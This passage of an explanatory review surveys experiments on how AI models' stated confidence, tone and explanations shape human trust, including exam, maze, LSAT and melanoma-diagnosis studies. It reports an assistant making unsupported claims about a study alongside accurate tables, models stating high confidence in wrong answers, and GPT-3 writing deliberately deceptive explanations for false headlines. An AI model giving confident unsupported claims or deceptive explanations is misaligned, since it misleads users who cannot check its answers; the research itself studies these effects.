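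| Task | GPT-5.6-sol: average stated confidence | GPT-5.6-sol: answers right | Fable 5: average stated confidence | Fable 5: answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9 | 97.1% | 89.3 | 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5 | 82.9% | 91.8 | 89.4% |
| Irrelevant documents added | 97.7 | 78.9% | 88.2 | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98 whatever the task. That was accurate for the charts but far too high for the documents, so a user who had learned to trust "98% sure" on easy questions would have been misled on harder ones. Fable 5's average confidence did not closely follow task difficulty either, but its confidence in each answer was a better guide to whether that answer was right. With irrelevant documents added, it was right in 72 of the 81 cases where its stated confidence was at least 90, and in one of the six where it was below 60.

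Sánchez's grading program probably made the models look more overconfident than they were, because it marked some right answers wrong when they used a different date format or a company's full name. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the harder version came with a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading reduced that share to about 50%. The exact figures are uncertain, but the models gave many wrong answers with high confidence under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

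When a reply contains no number, its tone can be just as uninformative. Sánchez used Fable 5 as an assistant while preparing the study. It produced accurate tables from the results files and, in the same conversation, made three unsupported claims about the study's design and files, with no obvious change in tone. Sánchez knew the study well enough to notice inconsistencies, and then checked the documents. A reader who knew less about the study might have taken the accurate tables as a reason to believe the rest.

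Overconfidence can also affect what a model does before it answers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that AI agents repeatedly have to decide whether to gather more evidence, verify a result or ask for help. An agent that overestimates its accuracy may skip a check that would have exposed a mistake.

### What tone and length do to readers

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States, most without expertise in the subjects covered. Each person saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the experiment mainly measured how people respond to wording.

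One group of participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities did so fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Most of the information about reliability in those probabilities therefore did not reach the readers.

Readers also overestimated the answers' accuracy, although the selection of questions may have exaggerated this. The researchers chose questions so that the models gave about as many uncertain answers as confident ones, and the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too optimistic about these questions. But the selection does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

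For other participants, the researchers had the models open their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the opening statement, in about nine words. Readers' confidence fell as the wording became less certain and rose with length. The extra text did not help them judge the answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the opening statement alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

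In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of a model's explanations separately from the quality of the reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. The researchers took sound explanations written by GPT-4V, left some intact and planted an error in the others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They then changed a few words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely") or confident ("definitely", "obvious").

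Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone had no clear effect on whether they agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system. Participants who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as those who read a sound explanation.

The rates for the three tones probably include explanations that contained no error, because participants noticed the three kinds of planted error 58% of the time on average. Part of the effect of a confident tone may therefore have been fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which participants noticed only 39% of the time, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. So confident wording seems to do the most harm with the kind of error that readers already miss most often. Missing steps were also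 the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined ordinary explanations from six models.

A friendly manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot weakened people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. People were more likely to trust this chatbot even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong".

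In these experiments, the manner of a reply influenced readers without helping them judge whether it was right. A confident tone raised trust in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues but not in the one by Park and colleagues. The designs may explain the difference. "I am not sure that the answer is B" is an explicit warning about a fact that most participants could not judge for themselves, whereas "perhaps" in a moral argument is easy to overlook, and most people have their own view of the verdict. Participants in the first experiment also saw many degrees of certainty and could compare them, while those in the second saw only one.

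These ratings don't show what people would do with an answer. Steyvers and colleagues came closest to measuring a decision by asking participants to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's reply. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' estimates became more accurate but their own answers did not improve, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one.

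Outside an experiment, a person who doubts an answer can look it up, ask someone or wait. Participants in the trivia version of the experiment were told not to look anything up, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure reliance in decisions with real consequences. Palod and colleagues gave people a reason to be careful by paying 25 cents for each correct judgement of an AI answer, but people still lost very little by misjudging one. If a chatbot tells someone "I am not sure this mole is harmless", a rating can show that the person believes it less than "I am sure", but not whether they will book an appointment.

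## What an explanation does to a reader's judgement

A reader who sees only an answer can only compare it with what they already know. An explanation gives them something else to judge it by, and researchers disagree about how people use it. Some think an explanation makes an AI system look competent regardless of its content. Others think readers treat an explanation as evidence and check it when the effort seems worthwhile. A third group thinks an explanation makes readers feel that they understand, and that readers mistake this feeling for a reason to believe the answer.

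### Competing accounts of why explanations persuade

The mere presence of a reason may influence people. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people complied more often with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found a similar effect with AI. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. They saw the answer and confidence of an AI system that was about as accurate as an unaided person. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions. The researchers adapted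 the LSAT arguments from an exam preparation book because they found no automated method that could write reasonable ones.

Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer "regardless of its correctness". With explanations, participants did better when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, worse when it was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. When asked how they had used the AI, only 2% of participants who answered LSAT questions described using the explanations to check it. On the book reviews, though, explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. The reviews that the AI got wrong were easy for most people, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing obvious mistakes.

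Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice about effort. To check an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, a person has to read the passage, which takes about as long as answering the question alone. Many people would rather accept the answer. A simple inequality captures the idea. Let *q* be the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *B* the benefit of avoiding it and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

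*q* × *d* × *B* > *c*

An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking easier or errors more visible, and so should higher stakes.

The account based on felt understanding starts from the finding that people judge their own understanding poorly. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes work by Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had read an AI system's explanations felt they understood the system but predicted its decisions poorly. Chatbots can easily produce this feeling because they arrange reasons and consequences in a neat order and use examples close to the reader's experience. Readers who feel they already understand are less likely to look anything up.

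All three accounts allow explanations to increase the acceptance of right answers, so the acceptance of wrong answers is the better test.

| How readers use the explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| As a sign of competence | More accepted | More accepted, by about as much |
| As evidence to check | More accepted if the reasons hold up | Fewer accepted if the error is easy to see, otherwise little change |
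| As a source of felt understanding | More accepted, with more confidence | More accepted if the explanation is easy to follow, with more confidence |

More than one account can be true of the same person. Taking an explanation as a sign of competence lowers a person's estimate of *q*, which makes checking seem less worthwhile. Feeling that they understand may also lead them to think they have already checked.

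### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. Following a coloured line takes much less effort than solving a maze that large alone. Other participants received the path as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves, and they accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer.

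Overreliance also fell when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always catches the error is worth at most 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. In an exploratory version, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

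The written directions did not make participants accept more wrong answers, which counts against the idea that people take any explanation as a sign of competence. But a list of turns does not sound much like expert reasoning, and the researchers had tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions".

Every wrong answer in the mazes also had a visible fault. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no kind of explanation makes this easy. When a chatbot misreads a contract, its explanation may contain no fault as obvious as a path through a wall.

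### Exam answers that readers could not easily check

Palod and colleagues recruited people who had finished high school and chose questions they could follow but probably not solve. These were mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. One group saw explanations that argued only for the answer, and another saw two-sided explanations, which argued for and against it.

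The paper reports precision (*P*), the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall (*R*), the share of right answers that participants accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that they accepted is *R*(1 − *P*) ÷ *P*. For the bare answer, this is 60.9 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or about 53.4%.

| What participants saw | Model that wrote the explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
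|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | None | 60.9% | 53.4% | 7.5 |
| Reasoning trace | DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0% | 55.3% | 20.7 |
| Summary of the trace | GPT-4o-mini | 64.6% | 52.0% | 12.6 |
| After-the-fact explanation, for the answer only | DeepSeek-V3 | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 |
| Two-sided explanation | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues also print acceptance rates directly, and these differ from the recalculated ones by up to 1.4 points.

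In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative" and say that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who read a trace accepted many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones, and they judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who read two-sided explanations. Participants who saw just the answer judged 53.8% correctly, barely better than chance, and their false trust was highest. Palod and colleagues suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own. That is plausible, but it implies that the other groups learned something from the explanations.

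The two-sided explanation has an advantage if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Compared with the group that saw the bare answer, readers of the traces accepted more answers of both kinds, while readers of the two-sided explanations accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in their acceptance from 53.4% to 46.9% amounts to six or seven judgements and could easily be chance. The rise in the acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 76.0% is less likely to be chance.

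None of the accounts fits these results neatly. If the after-the-fact explanations had worked only as a sign of competence, acceptance of right and wrong answers should have risen about equally, but it rose by 14 points for right answers and 5 points for wrong ones. If participants had checked the reasoning well, they should have accepted fewer wrong answers. The explanations seem to have made participants more likely to accept answers in general, while a little successful checking limited the increase for wrong ones.

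Participants also rated how familiar each problem was. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80.0% of bare answers correctly, and no type of explanation improved on that. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 46.7% of bare answers correctly, compared with 58.9% when they saw a trace. These subgroups are smaller still, but the pattern fits the idea that explanations help people check answers, since someone who can already solve the problem has little use for one.

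### Feeling sure without being right

Participants in the same experiment also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This suggests that the traces that gave people a sense of understanding misled them most. But participants gave the rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided that its conclusion was right.

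The two-sided explanations were an exception to this pattern. Participants judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found such an explanation helpful and 50.9% when they did not. A feeling of understanding may therefore be a better guide when the explanation includes the case against the answer.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared felt and actual understanding more directly, though not with a language model. They had 200 people learn to predict how a simulated classifier would label line graphs. Highlighting was meant to show which part of each graph had determined the label. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighting overlapped with that part. Participants predicted the labels less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Their ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding corresponded to their accuracy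 only when the highlighting was fully correct. Some participants predicted the labels well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) first describes an experiment in which students became more confident after seeing an AI's explanation, but not more accurate. The 27 master's students solved visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. They chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation, and could change their choice each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, changed little after they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

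The explanation did not help students catch errors either. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. The students were more sure of their answers but no more accurate, as the felt-understanding account predicts. However, the sample was small, and half of each student's puzzles came with a heat map (an image highlighting the areas that had influenced the AI) instead of a written explanation.

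Students were also more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they were less confident in their own first answer. When the two answers differed, they switched 81.8% of the time if their confidence was at its lowest and 35.9% if it was at its highest. They made that choice before they saw any explanation, so readers have often already decided whether to accept the AI's answer by the time they see one.

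### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues then gave separate groups of 20 students different kinds of support on ten hard visual puzzles, six of which the AI answered correctly. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those who also saw its explanation and 60.5% for those who saw a probability for each option. Students with explanations replaced 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers with the right one, compared with 37.5% for students with probabilities.

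The first version of the paper took its title from this contrast, a "persuasion paradox" in which fluent explanations increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, dropped the phrase and concluded that no kind of support was best for every task. The first version also described the differences in error recovery as highly significant, but printed the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy. The revised version gives p = .055 for the difference in recovery on the puzzles, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance.

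Some of the difference between the groups may also come from the puzzles or from the kinds of mistake each AI system makes. The researchers gave each group a separate set of ten puzzles, chosen to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers that came with written explanations, and a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied those that came with probabilities.

On ten LSAT questions, explanations helped a great deal. GPT-5 gave the answers, and again six were right.

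| Support in addition to the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers replaced with the right one | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Stated probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by GPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw GPT-5's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than students who saw only its answers. Each group faced 80 wrong answers in total. Students with the explanations corrected 38, still fewer than half, compared with 22 for the other group. GPT-5's stated probabilities helped little, partly because it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

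Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations help more when they match the form of the task. A reader has to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions, as participants in the maze experiment had to turn written directions into a path. An LSAT question is already a written argument, so the reader can compare the explanation with it line by line.

The instructions to the models may matter as much. The researchers asked Claude to explain its best choice for most of the puzzles, but for the LSAT questions they asked GPT-5 to write one or two sentences about each option and how it related to the argument. GPT-5's explanation was therefore closer to a comparison of the options than to a defence of one answer, and a student could notice if the case against another option was weak.

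An explanation that covers several options does not always help. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations for the AI's two most likely answers. These seemed to reduce overreliance in a pilot study with beer reviews, but in the main experiment they did not make participants clearly more accurate than explanations of the top answer alone. For the LSAT questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for every option, including the wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues reused these arguments as their expert explanations. These explanations helped less than GPT-5's, perhaps partly because a reader given plausible arguments for all four options still has to choose between them. But the two sets of explanations also differed in author and style, and the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

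### Persuasive and deceptive explanations

If explanations persuade mainly through their wording, more persuasive wording should make people follow the AI more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half read profiles of school students, with details such as weekly study time, past failures and absences, and predicted whether each student would pass a course. The other half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold. For each case, GPT-4o made a prediction and then explained it in the same reply. Its predictions were right roughly 67 to 76% of the time. Depending on their group, participants saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

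The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups. Participants followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. An extremely persuasive explanation did not increase reliance further, possibly because its exaggerated language put people off. Participants who saw it also took much longer to respond.

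An exploratory analysis found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This is what the competence account predicts, and overall accuracy can conceal it. With only two options, a person who rejects a wrong prediction automatically gives the right answer. If *p* is the share of predictions that are right, and explanations raise the acceptance of right predictions by Δ*r* and of wrong ones by Δ*w*, then

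Change in accuracy = *p*Δ*r* − (1 − *p*)Δ*w*

If an AI is right 70% of the time, and its explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept its right answers and its wrong ones, people's accuracy rises by 2 points even though they have become easier to mislead.

The task gave participants little chance to detect a wrong prediction. An explanation might accurately list several hours of study a week and no failed courses for a student who went on to fail. Participants could already see those facts in the profile, so the explanation gave them nothing new to check. However, they learned after each choice whether it was right, and Jones and colleagues found that such feedback makes people more sensitive to an assistant's record.

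Danry and colleagues studied deliberately deceptive explanations. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" for false news headlines and "This is FALSE because" for true ones. The 589 participants rated their belief in headlines from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the AI's verdict. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions, a smaller effect than that of the verdict alone.

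Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This may be because honest feedback often agrees with what a person already believes, which leaves less to change. The researchers had picked the best of several explanations for each headline, so an unselected explanation from the same model would probably have persuaded fewer people.

Participants paid some attention to the content of the explanations. A deceptive explanation of a false headline worked less well when its reasons did not logically support the verdict, though logical validity made no clear difference for true headlines. People who scored higher on a short test of the tendency to think twice before answering were not clearly better protected. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation. People can misjudge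 their own knowledge, so this does not show that real knowledge is useless.

### When an explanation exposes an error

An explanation exposes an error when the text contains a sign of it that is easier to recognise than the problem is to solve, such as a path that goes through a wall or two sentences that contradict each other. When Park and colleagues planted errors in a model's reasoning about social situations, participants' agreement with the verdict, on a seven-point scale, fell from 4.21 for sound reasoning to 3.52 for contradictions and 3.38 for invented details. Readers were therefore responding to the content of the explanation as well as its presence. But agreement fell only to 4.00 when steps were missing, which was the error participants noticed least often.

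Missing steps are hard to notice because every sentence that remains can be true. In the example of the child's medicine, the multiplication was correct but the conversion from pounds was missing. Reasons that are true but inconclusive, like those for predicting a student's exam result, cause a similar problem. In both cases, a reader who checks each statement finds no error and becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

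Readers' agreement with the conclusion may also affect how closely they check the reasoning. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, participants who agreed more with a verdict trusted the system much more (a correlation of 0.82) and were less likely to report an error in its reasoning (−0.29). Finding an error may have changed participants' view of the verdict, or those who already agreed may have had less reason to look for one.

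It may also matter which model writes the explanation. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 wrote both the one-sided and the two-sided explanations for DeepSeek-R1's answers, just as GPT-4V explained another system's diagnoses in the dermatology experiment. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues, the written explanations came from the model that gave the answer. A model's own working may show the slip that led to a wrong answer, such as a lost minus sign. A second model defending the answer did not make that slip and may write a more convincing argument without it. This could be why participants accepted wrong exam answers most often with one-sided explanations, though the rate was only three points higher than with reasoning traces. None of these experiments varied only which model wrote the explanation. GPT-4o's explanations of its own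 predictions did not help people reject the wrong ones, so it is clearly not enough for the same model to write both the answer and the explanation.

People can also use an explanation to decide what to check. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants cared most about the evidence behind the AI's verdict, whether or not they also saw an explanation. They found explanations useful as signs of where the system might be less reliable. Sources and inconsistencies within an explanation can serve the same purpose, but only if the reader opens the sources or notices the inconsistencies.

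## How the reader's knowledge changes the effect

Most of the experiments described so far tested a single kind of reader, usually members of the public or students. Xu and colleagues, whose study included the example of the misdiagnosed mole, tested members of the public, medical students and primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and a preprint from December 2025 gives the detailed figures. When the study was published, lead author Orson Xu quoted the same two main results in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics.

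### Members of the public

The 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed an ordinary mole or a melanoma. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence score. All but one group also saw either a heat map, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V.

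Participants were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much each kind of support raised or lowered their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
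| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation produced the largest gain and the largest loss, both roughly 50% larger than with the diagnosis alone. If participants had used the explanation to check the diagnosis, the loss should have been smaller. The results look more like those of people who take an explanation as a sign of competence.

The losses are larger than the gains partly because participants were already right about most photographs, so a wrong diagnosis could mislead them more often than a right one could correct them.

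The difference between the written explanation and the diagnosis alone is less certain than it looks in the table. Neither the extra gain (p = .18) nor the extra loss (p = .11) was statistically significant by itself, but the two combined were (p = .035). There is therefore reasonable evidence that the explanation made people's accuracy depend more on the AI's, and weaker evidence for the size of either effect.

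The quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists rated for accuracy and informativeness, seemed to matter little. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations raised accuracy 9 to 12 points more than poorly rated heat maps or similar photographs. Zewe adds in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the match between participants' confidence and their accuracy.

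Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but hardly changed on melanomas, so the AI mainly spared people false alarms. That is useful, but a missed melanoma is much more dangerous than an unnecessary appointment. The preprint does not break down the losses in accuracy in the same way, so it is unclear how often a wrong explanation led someone to dismiss a cancer.

The results also depend on how the researchers obtained the explanations. GPT-4V was justifying another model's diagnosis, and the prompt told it to list only reasons it was certain of and to say nothing else, which left no room for doubts or signs against the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the tone more confident. A chatbot that explained its own diagnosis and mentioned signs that didn't fit it might mislead fewer people.

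### How accurate the AI must be for an explanation to help

The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of when a written explanation is worth adding. Compared with the diagnosis alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when the AI was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). With *p* again as the share of the AI's answers that are right,

Change in accuracy = 4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*)

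At the 83.3% accuracy used in the experiment, the explanation adds about 2.9 points, which matches the difference between the first and last rows of the table. The explanation has no net effect when *p* is 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 57.5%. Below that, people would do better with the diagnosis alone.

They would do better still with no AI. By the same method, an AI that gives written explanations improves on unaided judgement only if it is right more than about 61% of the time, and one that gives only a diagnosis must be right more than about 63% of the time. So in this task, an AI accurate enough to improve on unaided judgement was also accurate enough for its explanations to raise average accuracy.

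However, an average counts every error equally. For every 100 photographs at 83.3% accuracy, the explanation prevents about 4 errors and causes about 1.1. If the errors it causes are on average more than 3.7 times as harmful as those it prevents, the explanation does more harm than good, even though overall accuracy rises. That could happen if it prevents mostly false alarms and causes some missed cancers.

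The calculation assumes that readers would treat a less accurate AI the same way, but they might not. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants seemed to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes about book reviews. If people followed a poor AI less, the explanation's benefit and harm would both shrink, and the break-even point could move. The inputs are also imprecise. After adjustment for participants' age, sex and other characteristics, the two differences were 5.1 and 6.2 points, which puts the break-even point at about 55%. The margin of error on the 6.2-point difference includes zero, so there may be no extra loss.

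### Physicians and medical students

The 153 primary care physicians (who averaged six years of experience) and 320 medical students had a harder task. They saw photographs of 34 skin conditions and typed the three diagnoses they thought most likely. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with it. Written explanations helped least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis and confidence score alone, though this difference could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any kind of support.

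Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against their training, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence for it, because they were so rarely right without the AI that their accuracy could hardly drop. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their accuracy score stays the same. Members of the public were right about 70% of the time, so their accuracy could drop much more.

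The physicians were cautious. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases. So they put its correct diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where it offered one. One of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time, so they often listed the right one lower down. Caution protects doctors from the AI's mistakes, but it can also lead them to reject good advice.

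Written explanations helped physicians judge how reliable their own answers were. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, this correlation held up better with written explanations than with the other kinds of support. For members of the public, written explanations had the opposite effect on wrong diagnoses. An explanation may therefore be useful to a physician even if it does not improve the diagnosis.

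Comparing the medical students with the physicians is fairer because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues classed participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. In both groups combined, the share was 7.3 percentage points lower among those who said they knew more about skin disease.

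The study can't establish that the students fall between the physicians and the public, because the students and the public had different photographs, different questions and different AI models. The contrast between physicians and the public may also partly reflect a difference in tasks, since one group named one of many diseases and the other chose between two.

The AI was also unusually accurate in the physicians' task because the researchers selected the photographs. In ordinary testing, the main model averaged 47.8% accuracy on the four conditions that made up most of the task. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 47.0% accuracy widened the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin. They warn that physicians may adopt more wrong suggestions from a less accurate system.

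### Who deferred, and whether the order mattered

Deferential participants tended to be less accurate before they saw the AI. Among the public, they were right 65.8% of the time unaided, compared with 72.5% for other participants. Among physicians, the gap was 19.4 points after adjustment. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead.

Part of this link comes from the definition of deference. Each member of the public saw only two photographs that the AI got wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and was right half the time would be wrong about both 25% of the time, and would then count as deferential. The figure is 9% for someone who is right 70% of the time and 78% for a physician who is right 11.5% of the time. The measure therefore reflects lack of skill as well as willingness to follow the AI, which may also explain some of the difference between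 students and physicians.

Weaker participants usually did better when they followed the AI. Members of the public who tended to defer to the AI gained 9.3 points from its help, while the others gained 3.8, which closed most of the gap between the two groups. A person with poor judgement who follows a good AI will make fewer mistakes overall, but will have no protection when the AI is wrong.

A tendency to think twice before answering may offer some protection. Physicians who scored higher on a test of this tendency deferred to the AI less often, although high scores on a similar test gave no clear protection in the experiment by Danry and colleagues. The tendency may help more if the reader also has medical knowledge.

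The study also varied when people saw the AI's diagnosis. Some made their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. The others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. Final accuracy was about the same either way, for both the public and physicians.

Seeing the AI first may still have made people more deferential. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who received written explanations, it was 19.0 points higher. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so this difference amounts to three or four people. After adjustment it fell to 12.1 points and could easily be due to chance (p = .15). Columbia DBMI describes clinicians who saw the AI first as "noticeably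 more likely to defer to it", which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

### What "expertise" includes

Physicians differ from the public in several ways, any of which could explain why the two groups respond differently to an explanation. The table shows how five of these differences might affect a reader when an AI wrongly tells them that a mole is melanoma.

| Trait | How it might help this reader |
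|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | They know that harmless moles can also be uneven |
| A prior opinion | They had already judged the mole harmless |
| The means to check | They can arrange a biopsy |
| AI literacy | They know that the stated reasons may not be what produced the diagnosis |
| Confidence in their own skill | They are willing to disagree with the AI |

These traits often occur together in doctors, but not always. A retired dermatologist has the knowledge but may no longer be able to order a biopsy. A patient with no medical training may be quite sure that a mole is harmless.

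### Knowledge, prior opinions and the means to check

Subject knowledge protects people best when they could have answered without the explanation. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, the people most likely to accept a wrong answer were those who thought they might be able to solve the problem with more time. People who knew the answer, and people who could not solve the problem at all, were less likely to accept one. A short account of how the AI had reached its answer misled the middle group most easily.

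Partial knowledge may be risky because readers can recognise a reason in an explanation without knowing how much weight to give it. Members of the public learned from the short guide to melanoma that "uneven halves" can be a sign of the disease. They had not seen the many harmless moles that also have uneven halves, so they could not judge how strong a sign it was.

Experience of a subject is also different from knowledge of it. Experience of skin disease did not make members of the public less deferential in either of two analyses by Xu and colleagues. In one, people with that experience were deferential more often than others, by 13.5 points. In the other, which included people who saw the AI's diagnosis first, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance.

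Explanations can still help knowledgeable readers. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma slightly more accurately with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone (82.7% versus 79.9%), although 20 of them did worse.

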